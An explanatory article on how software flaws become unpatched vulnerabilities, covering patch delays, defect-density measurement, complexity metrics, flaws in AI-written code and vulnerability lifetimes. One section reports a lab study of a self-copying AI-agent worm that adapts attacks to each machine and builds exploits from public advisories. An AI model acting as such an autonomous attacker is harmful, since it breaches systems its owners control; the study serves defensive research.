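# Software Complexity, Unpatched Vulnerabilities and Defence Against Autonomous Attackers

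## How a programming mistake becomes an unpatched machine

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone use a computer system in ways its owner did not permit, such as reading files or running programs. Developers fix a vulnerability by publishing a patch, a change to the software, but the patch protects only the machines on which somebody has installed it. Attackers can therefore exploit flaws that have no patch, often because no developer knows of them, and flaws whose patch has not yet reached every machine. The question is whether exploitation or repair is faster, and whether the answer changes when the attacker is a program that works without a person directing it.

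### One flaw, from 2019 to 2026

The flaw in this example is invented, though real flaws pass through the same stages. On 12 March 2019 a programmer adds a function to a free library (reusable code) for reading picture files. The function calculates how much memory a picture needs by multiplying its width by its height by four, since each dot takes four bytes. It does not check whether the result is too large to store. On a 32-bit processor the largest whole number that fits is 2³² − 1, about 4.29 billion, and anything above that starts again from zero, like the mileage counter of an old car. A picture 65,536 dots wide and 16,385 dots high needs 4,295,229,440 bytes, but the function gets 262,144 and reserves only that much, which is enough for a single row. It then writes the rest of the picture over whatever is stored next to that row in memory.

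Nobody notices the mistake, because few people have pictures of that size and the programmer's own computer has a 64-bit processor, which calculates the sum correctly. Later, a manufacturer of warehouse label printers builds the library into its product, which runs on a cheap 32-bit processor.

On 2 March 2026 a researcher finds the flaw by feeding malformed pictures to the library, and two days later she reports it to the volunteers who maintain the code. She sets the same terms as Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used products. The developer has 90 days to release a patch. If it meets that deadline, the details become public 30 days after the patch; otherwise they become public at the deadline. Project Zero still works this way. Its *Reporting Transparency* page lists flaws reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The volunteers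 add the missing check to their public source code on 20 April and release a new version of the library on 4 May.

None of this protects the printers yet, because their manufacturer still has to add the new library to its own software. An attacker compares the old and new versions of the library, sees which check was missing, and on 20 May breaks into a printer with a specially made picture. The manufacturer releases its update on 15 June. A logistics company with 300 of the printers tries the update on two of them in late June and installs it on nearly all the rest during a weekend shutdown on 18 July. The last printer, in a branch office, is missing from the company's inventory and does not get the update until 9 November.

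### Bug, vulnerability, exploit

The missing check is a bug, a defect in the code. Many bugs don't affect security. If the programmer had swapped red and blue, for example, some labels would have come out in odd colours, but no intruder would have gained anything. *Bugs Framework (BF)* (Bojanova, 2024), a classification from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a vulnerability as a chain that starts with a bug and ends in an error that an attacker can use. In the printer, the chain runs from the missing check to the wrong sum, then to the undersized block of memory, and finally to data being written beyond the end of that block. Restoring the check removes the vulnerability. In Bojanova's scheme, a repair further down the chain only mitigates it, because the original defect remains.

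An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a vulnerability. In this case, the exploit is the oversized picture. A vulnerability exists whether or not anyone has written an exploit for it, and a published exploit does not prove that anyone has used it in an attack.

Once somebody discloses a vulnerability, it normally gets an entry and a reference number in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) leave the numbering to authorised organisations, many of which supply the software in question. Under these rules, behaviour that has no effect on security should not count as a vulnerability, but an insecure default setting should, so a CVE entry need not stem from a mistake in the code. The rules also state that if memory overflows only when a number has overflowed first, as in the printer,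 the two conditions should count as one vulnerability. The number of CVE entries therefore depends on what people have found, disclosed and agreed to count, and is a poor guide to how many flaws remain.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a much shorter list of flaws that attackers have actually used, called the "known exploited vulnerabilities" (KEV) catalogue. It advises organisations to use the catalogue when they decide what to patch first. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires each entry to have a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor. The printer flaw would qualify once CISA had reliable evidence of the May attack. Other bodies keep their own lists. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, a study from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre,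 Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) warn that such catalogues can list a flaw years after the first attack.

### Unknown, zero-day, and patched somewhere else

Nobody knew of the printer flaw from March 2019 to March 2026, though anyone who found it could have exploited it. If an attacker had done so in 2024, it would have been a zero-day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's report on zero-day exploitation in 2025 defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated vulnerability repair, uses the term for any flaw without a patch, exploited or not, and calls the flaw an "N-day" once a patch is out. Google's definition is more useful here because it requires an actual attack.

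The attack of 20 May is harder to classify. A patch for the library had existed for sixteen days, so the flaw was no longer a zero-day, but the company that owned the printer still had nothing to install. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the period when a component's supplier has a fix but the firms that build the component into their products have not yet adopted it. Phones have the same problem. According to *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (2024), a study of flaws in Android chipsets, the chip manufacturer develops the patch and then supplies it to the phone makers, who still have to get it to their customers.

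### Whose delay it is

The invented dates give the following intervals.

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability lifetime | Flaw written, 12 March 2019 | Repair in the code, 20 April 2026 | 7 years and 39 days |
| Library developers' delay | Report, 4 March 2026 | Library release, 4 May | 61 days |
| Upstream patch gap | Library release, 4 May | Printer update, 15 June | 42 days |
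| Time to patch, most printers | Printer update, 15 June | Installation, 18 July | 33 days |
| Time to patch, last printer | Printer update, 15 June | Installation, 9 November | 147 days |
| Time to exploit | Library release, 4 May | First known attack, 20 May | 16 days |
| Exposure window, last printer | Discovery, 2 March | Installation, 9 November | 252 days |

The time to exploit depends greatly on the starting point. Counted from the printer update instead of the library release, it is minus 26 days. The meaning of "time to patch" also varies. Here it means the owner's share of the delay, but Bonhomme and Dulaunoy describe a 2015 framework that uses it for the vendor's share, from the report to the fix, and calls the owner's share the "time of exposure". They add that the installation date is specific to each organisation and is not public, so outsiders can read release dates in a vendor's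 notices but need another way to learn when owners install the fix.

Developers need time for more than writing the fix. *Talos* (2017), a study of stopgap protections for flaws that still await a patch, divides the work into assessing the report, writing the patch and checking that it breaks nothing else, and reports that several patches needed more than one attempt. Handovers also add time. *On the Threat of npm Vulnerable Dependencies in Node.js Applications* (2020) explains that in npm, the public collection of reusable JavaScript packages, a report goes to a security team, which confirms it before notifying the package's maintainers.

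A repair can reveal the flaw it fixes. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) describes how the developers of the Firefox browser put an approved patch into their public code before releasing the new version to users. In the printer example, anyone who reads the library's code between 20 April and 4 May can see the repair before there is a release to install. Keeping quiet about the security purpose of a change offers limited protection because researchers and criminals both analyse patches to see what they fix, as Jericho (2026) points out in *vulnerability embargos are dead*.

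Once a patch is released, the machine's owner has to apply it. According to Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, also from NIST, an organisation commonly ranks the patch against others, schedules it, obtains it, checks that it is genuine, tests it, installs it, restarts the machine if necessary and verifies that the patch has taken effect. It should keep monitoring the machine afterwards, because restoring an old backup can bring the flaw back. Owners may have to delay a patch because the machine can stop only during a monthly maintenance period, or because a regulated device needs new certification before anyone changes it. Thorough testing also gives attackers more time, but a company that skips it risks halting its own warehouse. Souppaya and Scarfone conclude that many organisations cannot keep up with patching because they have so many installed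 components.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and vendors handle new flaws, treats finishing a fix and installing it as separate events in its formal model. *CVD Case State Model Introduction* describes a case by six yes-or-no facts: whether the vendor knows, whether a fix is ready, whether the fix is deployed, whether the public knows, whether an exploit is public, and whether anyone has observed attacks. The first three can only happen in that order, which gives four possible positions. The other three can each be true or false whatever the vendor does, which gives eight combinations, so there are 4 × 8 = 32 states. In four of them, a fix is ready but not installed while attacks are under way, and the last printer was in one of those from 15 June to 9 November. Online software that the vendor runs on its own servers can avoid this delay, because the vendor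 also owns the machines and can install a fix as soon as it is finished.

### Why size matters

A longer program gives programmers more places to make a mistake, though length is not the only cause. Researchers measure the frequency of mistakes as defect density, the number of known defects per thousand lines of code.

Parts of a program also affect each other. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, and a hundred parts can form 4,950. Most pairs never interact, but the only way to be sure which ones do is to check. Bojanova notes that some vulnerabilities do harm only in combination, so a reviewer who examines each part separately may find nothing alarming.

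The number of possible configurations grows even faster. A program with 20 settings, each either on or off, has more than a million possible combinations, and no developer tests them all. The printer flaw depended on the configuration in this way. It was harmless on the programmer's machine but dangerous on another type of processor.

Reusing a library saves work, but it also spreads the library's flaws to products that its developers have never heard of. BadAlloc, the real pattern on which the printer flaw is modelled, covers more than 25 similar CVE entries in operating systems for small devices, standard libraries and development kits. Some of the code dates back to the early 1990s. A flaw in a shared component can therefore need separate patches from many firms, each of which must then be installed.

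### Worms and AI agents

Autonomous attack software chooses targets and carries out the steps of an intrusion without a person directing each one. The classic form is the worm, which copies itself from machine to machine using flaws its author chose beforehand. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) observes that patching those flaws has so far been enough to interrupt a worm's spread. A worm that carries a single exploit can be stopped with one patch, provided that owners install it, but often they have not. When the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals in 2017, a patch for the flaw it used had been available for months.

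An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which plans and acts over many steps. When the printer update blocks the oversized picture, an agent can try a different flaw or a weak password, and a sufficiently capable one might search the printer's software for a flaw that nobody has reported. An agent that copies itself is also a worm. Guan and colleagues built one and released it on an isolated laboratory network, where it devised a separate attack for each machine. It also made working exploits from public notices about flaws disclosed after its language model was trained. Because the researchers had planted known vulnerabilities in the network, the experiment is evidence that such a worm can switch between known flaws and quickly exploit newly disclosed ones, but it does not establish that the worm can discover new flaws.

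The ability to switch between flaws is enough to let an attacker enter many more machines. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 20 known flaws is unpatched on 5% of machines. A worm that exploits one of them can enter 5% of the machines, while an agent that can exploit any of the 20 can enter 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, if the missing patches are distributed independently. The real figure would probably be lower, because a neglected machine is likely to lack many patches at once. Even so, the owner has to fix every flaw the agent can use, whereas one patch would have stopped the worm.

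Whether defenders stay ahead of attackers depends on how fast programmers introduce flaws, attackers and defenders discover them, developers repair the ones defenders find, owners install the repairs, and attackers turn the flaws they know about into working exploits. Faster discovery by defenders helps only if repair and installation keep pace. If researchers find twice as many flaws and developers repair them all, but owners install no more patches than before, more published flaws will remain exploitable on some machines.

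## Measuring the size, complexity and defect density of code

Defect density, the number of known defects per thousand lines of code (KLOC), depends on how researchers count lines and define defects. Published figures range from about 0.1 to 30.

### Counting lines

The repaired function from the picture library might look like this in the programming language C:

```c
/* Reserve memory for one picture. */
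unsigned char *make_buffer(uint32_t width, uint32_t height)
{
    uint32_t size;

    if (width == 0)
        return NULL;

    if (height > UINT32_MAX / 4 / width)
        return NULL;

    size = width * height * 4;
    return malloc(size);
}
```

The function is 14 lines long. It has 10 lines without the comment and the three blank lines, and 8 if the two lines that hold only a brace are also left out. Putting each "return NULL" on the same line as its test would reduce the count to 6. One defect in this function would give a density of 71 defects per thousand lines by the first count and 167 by the last, although the code does the same thing in both cases.

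Counts of lines of code usually exclude blank lines and comments. *LLMxCPG* (2025), a study of vulnerability detection, defines lines of code as the physical lines that contain executable statements, declarations or definitions. Coverity, which sells a tool for finding defects, uses a similar rule in its *Open Source Report* (2008) and counts a line with several statements as one line.

A generator can turn the description of a file format into thousands of lines of code that nobody edits by hand. An analyst has to decide whether to count these lines. Counting them increases the program's measured size and, if the generator works well, lowers its defect density.

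Build options can change the count far more. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, supports many kinds of processor and device, and whoever compiles it (turns the source code into a program the machine can run) chooses which parts to include. A scan normally covers only those parts. *One year of Coverity work* (Corbet, 2014) describes how the kernel developer Dave Jones selected 6,955 options to switch on almost everything for his scans.

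### Defects and vulnerabilities per line

Vulnerability density counts only known vulnerabilities, which are much rarer than defects in general, so it is easier to read per million lines.

*Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, 2010) counted 66 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in Windows Vista by April 2009. Vista had more than 40 million lines of code, so its density was at most 1.65 vulnerabilities per million lines. *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (Shin, Meneely and colleagues, 2011) traced 258 vulnerabilities in the kernel of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, which had over three million lines. That is at most 86 per million lines, about fifty times the Vista figure.

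The two studies counted vulnerabilities differently, so their figures do not show that Linux was fifty times less secure than Vista. Zimmermann and colleagues took their count from a public catalogue and divided it by the size of all of Windows, while Shin and colleagues went through three and a half years of defect reports and patches for the kernel alone. Outsiders can also read the Linux code and look for flaws, so Vista's lower figure may partly reflect less searching.

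### The Coverity scans

Coverity's static analysis tool examines source code without running it and reports patterns that usually indicate a mistake, such as a function that reserves memory and never releases it. The tool began as a research project at Stanford University, and its developers tried it on Linux early on.

In December 2004 the company announced that it had found 985 defects in the 5.7 million lines of the Linux 2.6 kernel, or about 0.17 per KLOC. In LinuxInsider's *Bug Ferret Gives Linux High Grades*, the company's chief executive, Seth Hallem, put typical commercial software at 10 to 20 defects per KLOC, roughly 60 to 120 times as many. However, he had not scanned Windows and admitted he could not call Linux more secure without doing so.

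The higher figures probably came from a different kind of count. In *Bugs per kLOC*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, man_ls (2004) argued that the often-quoted figure of 20 or 30 defects per KLOC must describe code before any testing. man_ls roughly estimated 1 to 5 for commercial software after release and as little as 0.1 for critical programs such as those of the Space Shuttle. The comment also pointed out that Linux would still have defects after its developers fixed all 985, so 0.17 could only be a lower bound.

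Coverity's later figures put open-source code much closer to commercial code than Hallem's ratio did. The 2008 report covers about 250 open-source projects, which averaged 0.30 defects per KLOC in their first scans and 0.25 in their latest. Individual projects ranged from zero to 1.22. Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Open Source Report 2014* (2015), published after Synopsys had bought Coverity, gave 0.61 for open-source code and 0.76 for commercial code, which makes the open-source figure a fifth lower.

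Even that order depends on which defects are counted. Synopsys looked for weaknesses on a standard list of serious ones in web applications, and found 8.61 per 100,000 lines in open-source Java projects and 0.56 in commercial ones. The samples contained 84 open-source and 86 commercial projects and left out every project in which the tool found no such weakness, so they are poor guides to Java code in general. The figures do suggest that firms under pressure to meet a security standard fix the defects on its list first.

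The rise from 0.25 to 0.61 does not mean open-source code had become worse. For the 2008 report, Coverity used an old version of its tool, with twelve types of check, to keep the results comparable over time. With most of its checks switched on, the company typically found about one defect per KLOC. It warned readers against comparing the two figures, since a more aggressive setting finds more defects and raises more false alarms.

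Density can also fall while the number of defects rises. Between the 2013 and 2014 reports, the average for open-source code fell from 0.66 to 0.61 defects per thousand lines, while the amount of code scanned grew from 260 million to 500 million lines. Multiplying density by size gives about 172,000 defects in the first report and 305,000 in the second. Much of this growth came from adding projects to the sample, and the drop in density was smaller than the margin of error of 0.09. But the same arithmetic applies to a single product as it grows, and its users are exposed to the total number of defects.

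### Five scans of the Linux kernel

Open-source developers can use the scanning service for free, and several people have submitted their own copies of the Linux kernel. The table gives the results in date order for Coverity Scan's *My Linux Kernel Static Analysis* (2023), and its *mluis/linux*, *xvim/linux-kernel*, *ratnaker-gautam/linux-6.15.1* and *ChelsyRatnawat/linux* (all 2025).

| Scan | Lines analysed | Defects per KLOC | Outstanding defects |
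|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 20,598,294 | 0.44 | 9,095 |
| February 2025 | 6,255,081 | 1.15 | 7,202 |
| March 2025 | 21,727,098 | 1.03 | 22,449 |
| July 2025 | 860,715 | 0.81 | 694 |
| August 2025 | 14,078,234 | 0.75 | 10,570 |

The largest build has 25 times as many lines as the smallest, most likely because the users selected different parts of the kernel. Multiplying size by density gives the number of outstanding defects, apart from rounding: 20,598 × 0.44 is about 9,060, and 21,727 × 1.03 is about 22,380. The later of these two builds is only 5% larger but has more than twice as many defects. The kernel may have got worse in the twenty months between them, but a newer tool or different settings could also explain the increase.

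The results for integer overflow, the type of mistake in the printer example, support that suspicion. Coverity Scan listed 253 integer overflows in June 2023, 592 in March 2025 and 994 in August 2025, even though the August build had a third fewer lines than the March one. The twelve categories in the 2008 report do not include integer overflow.

Even one user's figures can change sharply between scans. Between the scans of 16 January and 6 March 2025, 20,963 defects disappeared from the results for the xvim copy of the kernel and 3,140 new ones appeared. Only 7,146 defects have the status "fixed", so a change in the build or the settings is a more plausible explanation than 20,963 repairs in seven weeks.

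At the 2004 density of 0.17 defects per thousand lines, growth alone would have brought the total to about 3,560 defects in the 20.6 million lines of June 2023. The tool found 9,095, and the effects of worse code and a better tool cannot be separated using these numbers.

Jones's scans allow a fairer comparison, because he ran them regularly on similar builds. According to Corbet, the kernel's defect density fell from 0.68 in version 3.11 to 0.52 about a year later, even as developers kept adding code. Part of that fall may only reflect repairs to the mistakes the tool could recognise. For this reason, a comment in *Coverity's kernel code quality study* (2004), another LWN discussion, recommends comparing the first scans of different projects.

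### Cyclomatic complexity and churn

Length is a crude measure, and many programmers believe that complicated code is more dangerous than long code. Researchers often measure how complicated code is by its cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. This is the number of linearly independent paths through the code, meaning the size of the smallest set of paths from which one can build all the others.

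The picture function can be drawn as six dots, one each for the two tests, the two early returns, the final calculation and the exit. Seven arrows connect them, since each test leads to two places and each of the other three steps leads to the exit. The complexity is arrows minus dots plus two, so 7 − 6 + 2 = 3. A quicker method is to count the yes-or-no decisions and add one.

Without the second test, which the programmer forgot in 2019, the function is shorter and its complexity drops to 2, but an attacker can write past the end of the reserved memory. A missing check makes code look simpler, so nobody should expect cyclomatic complexity to find this sort of flaw on its own.

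Zimmermann and colleagues define code churn as the number of lines that programmers add, modify or delete during development, and also count how often programmers edit each part of the code. A programmer who changes old code may not know what its author assumed, and each edit is another chance to make a mistake.

### Whether the numbers predict vulnerabilities

If measures of size, complexity or defect density could identify the vulnerable parts of a program, defenders could inspect those parts first. Precision and recall describe how well a method predicts which files are vulnerable. Precision is the share of flagged files that are vulnerable, and recall is the share of vulnerable files that the method flags. Both matter, because a method that flags every file has perfect recall but doesn't help defenders choose what to inspect first.

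Shin and colleagues tested 28 measures on the Firefox browser and the Red Hat kernel. For Firefox, they trained a statistical model on past releases and used it to predict which files in the next release would later need a security fix. They hoped to find at least 70% of the vulnerable files while flagging no more than 25% of the others.

Nearly all the measures differed on average between vulnerable and other files. For Firefox, models that used churn or the history of who had worked on a file identified 68% to 88% of the vulnerable files and wrongly flagged 17% to 26% of the others. Models that used only complexity identified 76% to 86% of the vulnerable files but raised more false alarms, wrongly flagging up to 34% of the others. For the kernel, no model based only on complexity met the target.

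Precision was below 5% everywhere, because fewer than 1.4% of the files were vulnerable and even a modest rate of false alarms far outnumbered the correct detections. In one Firefox release of about 11,000 files, the combined model flagged 2,640, of which fewer than 80 (under 3%) had a known vulnerability. Shin and colleagues calculated that one engineer spending a day on each flagged file would need more than seven years.

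The flagged files also tended to be long. Compared with picking files at random, the complexity models reduced the number of Firefox lines to inspect by 7% at best and increased it by 3% at worst. Churn and developer history did better, reducing it by 16% to 42%.

The Vista study had the opposite problem, as its models missed most of the vulnerable binaries (the compiled files that make up Windows). Zimmermann and colleagues trained the models to predict which binaries would need a security update. They used two-thirds of the binaries for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this with 100 random divisions. The best groups of measures had a median precision of 0.667, so about two out of three flagged binaries were vulnerable. The highest median recall was about 0.2, which means finding about one in five of the vulnerable binaries.

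Some of the contrast comes from how the researchers prepared their training data. Shin and colleagues discarded most of the harmless files so that the data had equal numbers of harmless and vulnerable files, which makes a model more likely to flag a file. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the real proportions. A security team can make a similar choice, depending on whether it would rather waste time on harmless code or miss vulnerable code.

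Zimmermann and colleagues got better recall, 0.40, with precision still about 0.6, when they looked at which other components each binary used. They attribute the improvement to what these connections reveal about a program's function. Software that connects to the internet, for instance, shares certain components and is more likely to have vulnerabilities. An attacker has to reach a flaw before using it, and counts of lines or branches don't measure whether that is possible.

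### What remains after allowing for size

In Windows Vista, the number of vulnerabilities in a binary correlated only weakly with its lines of code (rank correlation 0.281) and its total complexity (0.276). The two correlations are almost equal, and complexity may just be another measure of length.

*Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) reports about one decision for every four executable lines in the programs of a mature software library. A linear fit between the two measures accounted for about 92.5% of the variation. Coverity likewise found that complexity rose with project size, but a project's average function length had almost no relation to its defect density.

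Statisticians can separate the two with a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two things go together once a third is held constant. The Vista study does not give the correlation between size and complexity, so suppose, for illustration, that it was 0.96, about as high as in the software library. The part of complexity's link with vulnerabilities that size does not explain is then

(0.276 − 0.281 × 0.96) / √((1 − 0.281²) × (1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.02.

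With a correlation of 0.9 instead, the answer is about 0.06. Almost nothing is left in either case.

*Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) describes work by El Emam and colleagues on classes, the units that make up many modern programs. Most of the standard complexity measures for classes were no longer associated with faults after the researchers controlled for class size.

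A reasonable objection to this method, made in *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (2015), is that it makes little sense to ask what happens when the connections between parts increase and the number of lines stays the same, because adding a connection usually means adding lines. A partial correlation near zero therefore does not prove that complexity is harmless. However, the line count is easier to obtain than complexity measures and predicts where the flaws are nearly as well.

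Language models have not always found vulnerabilities much better than these simple counts. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with a classifier that saw only 23 numbers for each function, such as the count of loops or memory operations. The comparison used about 220,000 C and C++ functions from more than 750 projects. The best language model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 20.7 out of 100, and the classifier scored 20.3. A single measure reached more than 90% of the language models' performance.

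When Weissberg and colleagues altered a function to change one of the measures, the models' predictions tended to shift too. The models had apparently learned to recognise code that looks risky. They dated from 2024 or earlier and judged one function at a time, so the result does not carry over to AI agents that can run a program and test a suspected flaw.

### Flaws in AI-written code

Language models now write a growing share of new code, which can change both the amount of code and its density of flaws. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C. In each pair, a person wrote one function for an open-source project, and an AI assistant wrote the other from the description that accompanied the human version.

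The AI functions had about half the lines and half the cyclomatic complexity of the human functions, but static analysis produced more security findings for them in Python and Java, and those findings were more severe. In C, the human functions had more high-severity memory-misuse findings. After the researchers controlled for size, complexity was again only weakly related to defects.

The comparison is not entirely fair to either side. The human-written functions came from working projects, where years of use can force programmers to add code for unusual cases, while the assistants saw only a description. Measuring defects by density also makes shorter code look worse. If a 20-line function and a 10-line function that do the same job each have one defect, their densities are 50 and 100 defects per KLOC, but a program gets one defect whichever function it uses.

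Improta and colleagues later gave Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model from the AI company Anthropic, 600 tasks that had already proved especially error-prone. Its code had defects in about two-thirds of the tasks and security findings in about one-third. These rates should be lower on ordinary tasks, but newer models evidently still make such mistakes.

In real projects the gap appears smaller. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched public code for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". They matched each AI-written piece with older code from the same project, in the same language and of similar length. Across more than 50 measures, the differences were much smaller than laboratory studies had suggested. Developers may review AI code carefully before they publish it, and those who label it may be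 more careful than those who don't.

Other studies give different rates because they count different things. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites security testing by Wessling in which 45% of AI-written samples failed, with no improvement in newer or larger models. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) examined files that developers had chosen to publish on the code-hosting site GitHub and had attributed to AI tools, and found no detectable weakness in 87.9% of them.

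Even within the GitHub study, which language looks safer depends on whether weaknesses are measured per file or per line. Between 16% and 19% of the Python files had a weakness, against 2.5% to 7% of the files in TypeScript, a language for web applications. Per line, the order reversed for one tool, GitHub Copilot, whose Python code had one weakness per 1,739 lines (0.58 per KLOC) and whose TypeScript code had one per 905 lines (1.10 per KLOC).

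Humans still introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in the sample of *AI Code in the Wild* (2025). To compare the safety of human and AI code, we also need to know how much of the code each wrote. For example, if AI had written 10% of the lines and introduced 20% of the vulnerabilities, its code would have more than twice the vulnerability density of human code.

The amount of code may matter more than any of these differences. The Linux code in Coverity's scans grew from 5.7 million lines in 2004 to about 10 million in 2014 and more than 20 million in 2023, mostly before AI assistants were common. If AI tools reduced defect density by a quarter but doubled the amount of code, the number of defects would still rise by half. Someone also has to review the extra code, but *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that developers tend to trust generated code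 too much and skip critical checks.

### Flaws that a scan misses

A static analysis tool finds the patterns that its makers have programmed it to detect. The OpenSSL team began using Coverity's tool regularly only after researchers disclosed Heartbleed in 2014, a flaw in the OpenSSL library, which encrypts much of the traffic on the web. Tim Hudson, a co-founder of the project, told Synopsys that after Coverity updated the tool, his team used it to look for similar mistakes. A clean scan is weak evidence that code is free of a type of mistake that nobody has yet described.

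The tool also reports harmless code. In 2008, Coverity put its false alarms below 14%, based on the judgement of the projects' own developers. Many of the remaining findings have little to do with security. Jones told Corbet that only a small minority of the kernel reports were serious. He also said that Trinity, a program that tests the kernel with unusual requests, had found more security problems than Coverity.

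In 2004 Hallem claimed that almost every bug could be triggered from outside and was therefore a vulnerability, but his company's 2008 report gives no estimate of how many of its findings affect security. It gives the example of a program that fails to release memory. This hardly matters if the program runs for a second, but on a web server an attacker may be able to repeat the request that causes the leak until the machine runs out of memory and stops.

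Some findings are exploitable in principle. The developers of the PostgreSQL database credited Coverity's tool with finding a buffer overflow that received a CVE number and affected every version they still supported. But in the Linux kernel, most of the places where the tool reported unchecked data from users were behind a permission check, so an ordinary user could not immediately exploit them.

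No fixed ratio can convert a scan's total into a number of vulnerabilities, because the ratio would differ between a kernel and a web application, and between C and languages that prevent many memory errors automatically. A defect count also doesn't include the age of each flaw, so a mistake from last week and one from the 1990s add the same amount to the density.

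## How long vulnerabilities survive in code

The hypothetical printer flaw stayed in the library's code for seven years before anyone fixed it. Real vulnerabilities in large open-source programs last about four years on average, though the figure depends on how researchers determine when each one was introduced.

### Dating a flaw from the project's history

Most open-source projects keep their code in a version control system such as git, which stores each change as a dated "commit". Git's "blame" command shows which commit last changed a given line. To estimate when a flaw was introduced, researchers start from the commit that repaired it, run "blame" on the lines the repair changed, and treat the commits they find as the flaw's likely origin.

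This doesn't work when a repair only adds code, because new lines have no earlier history. The printer repair, for example, added two lines: the missing test and the "return" below it. For such repairs, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, run "blame" on the lines just before and after the addition.

Suppose that the line after the new test dates from 12 March 2019, when the programmer made the mistake, but that a colleague tidied up the line before it on 12 March 2022. One neighbouring line gives the right date and the other is three years out. Alexopoulos and colleagues take a weighted average:

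estimated date = (b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + …) / (b₁ + b₂ + …)

Here d is the date of each commit and b is the number of times "blame" led to it. Both commits have a weight of 1, so the estimate is 10 September 2020, and the flaw appears 18 months younger than it is.

Errors of this size are common. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the Chromium browser and the Apache web server. Developers or other researchers had already identified the origins of these vulnerabilities, and their true lifetimes averaged 1,248 days. The method overestimated lifetimes by 117 days on average, but its errors had a standard deviation of 933 days, so an estimate for a single flaw is of little use.

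In an average, however, the overestimates and underestimates largely cancel out. Assuming that the method is right on average, the margin of error is about 395 days for a group of 20 flaws and 176 days for a group of 100. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore required at least 20 flaws for every average. Trying to identify the single commit that introduced a flaw works less well. An earlier method, which picks the commit that "blame" returns most often, was right only about 40% of the time on the flaws with known origins, although its developers had reported an accuracy of 96%.

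### Four years on average

Alexopoulos and colleagues linked 5,914 CVE entries from 11 projects to their fixes and calculated lifetimes for 5,436 of them. They measured each lifetime from the first commit that contributed to the flaw to the last commit that fixed it. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, or just over four years, and the median was 1,078 days, or just under three years.

| Project | Mean lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
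|---|---|---|
| Chromium (browser) | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| FFmpeg (video and audio) | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Firefox (browser) | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| QEMU (machine emulator) | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Wireshark (network analysis) | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Apache HTTP Server | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| PostgreSQL (database) | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PHP (web programming language) | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| tcpdump (network analysis) | 8.7 | 8.9 |

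The two browsers and the kernel account for most of the vulnerabilities and lower the overall mean. If each project counts equally, the mean is 5.3 years. Projects with older code also tend to have older flaws, so the table does not show which developers were more careful.

Vulnerability lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. The share of vulnerabilities that last longer than t days is about e^(−t/1501). Half are gone after 1,040 days, and about 9% last more than ten years. The curve fits well up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of the data.

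If the lifetime of an individual flaw follows an exponential distribution, a flaw that somebody will eventually find has about a 22% chance of being repaired in the next year, whether it is one month or eight years old. An old flaw is then no less likely than a new one to be discovered by a developer or an attacker.

The mean lifetime also gives a rough estimate of how many vulnerabilities a program contains. If developers repair 100 vulnerabilities a year and each has been in the code for 4.1 years on average, then at any time the code contains about 410 vulnerabilities that somebody will later find, provided the rates stay steady. An attacker who can search code well can use any of these, as well as any that developers would never have found.

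### Older code, older flaws

Across all the projects, the mean lifetime of repaired flaws rose by about 43 days a year. The rise was statistically significant for Chromium, Linux and the Apache server, while Firefox, Wireshark, tcpdump and FFmpeg had no particular trend. For 867 kernel flaws with known origins, repaired between 2011 and 2020, the increase was 155 days a year.

One hopeful explanation for this is that programmers are making fewer new mistakes, so old ones make up a growing share of what is left to repair. In 2010, Corbet quoted a kernel developer as saying that most newly disclosed holes were ancient ones uncovered by new analysis tools, and that developers were fixing security problems faster than they created them.

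In that case, the distribution should have changed shape, with fewer young vulnerabilities and more old ones. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that it stayed exponential while its mean rose. They think it more likely that programmers add vulnerabilities at least as fast as they fix them, and that the vulnerabilities age along with the code around them.

Researchers dated every line of code in four projects, as it stood on 1 July of each year, to compare the code's age with the lifetime of its vulnerabilities. The two averages rose together in Chromium, Linux and the Apache server, and both fell slightly in Firefox. In all four projects, the average vulnerability lifetime was shorter than the average age of ordinary code, and in Chromium the gap widened over time.

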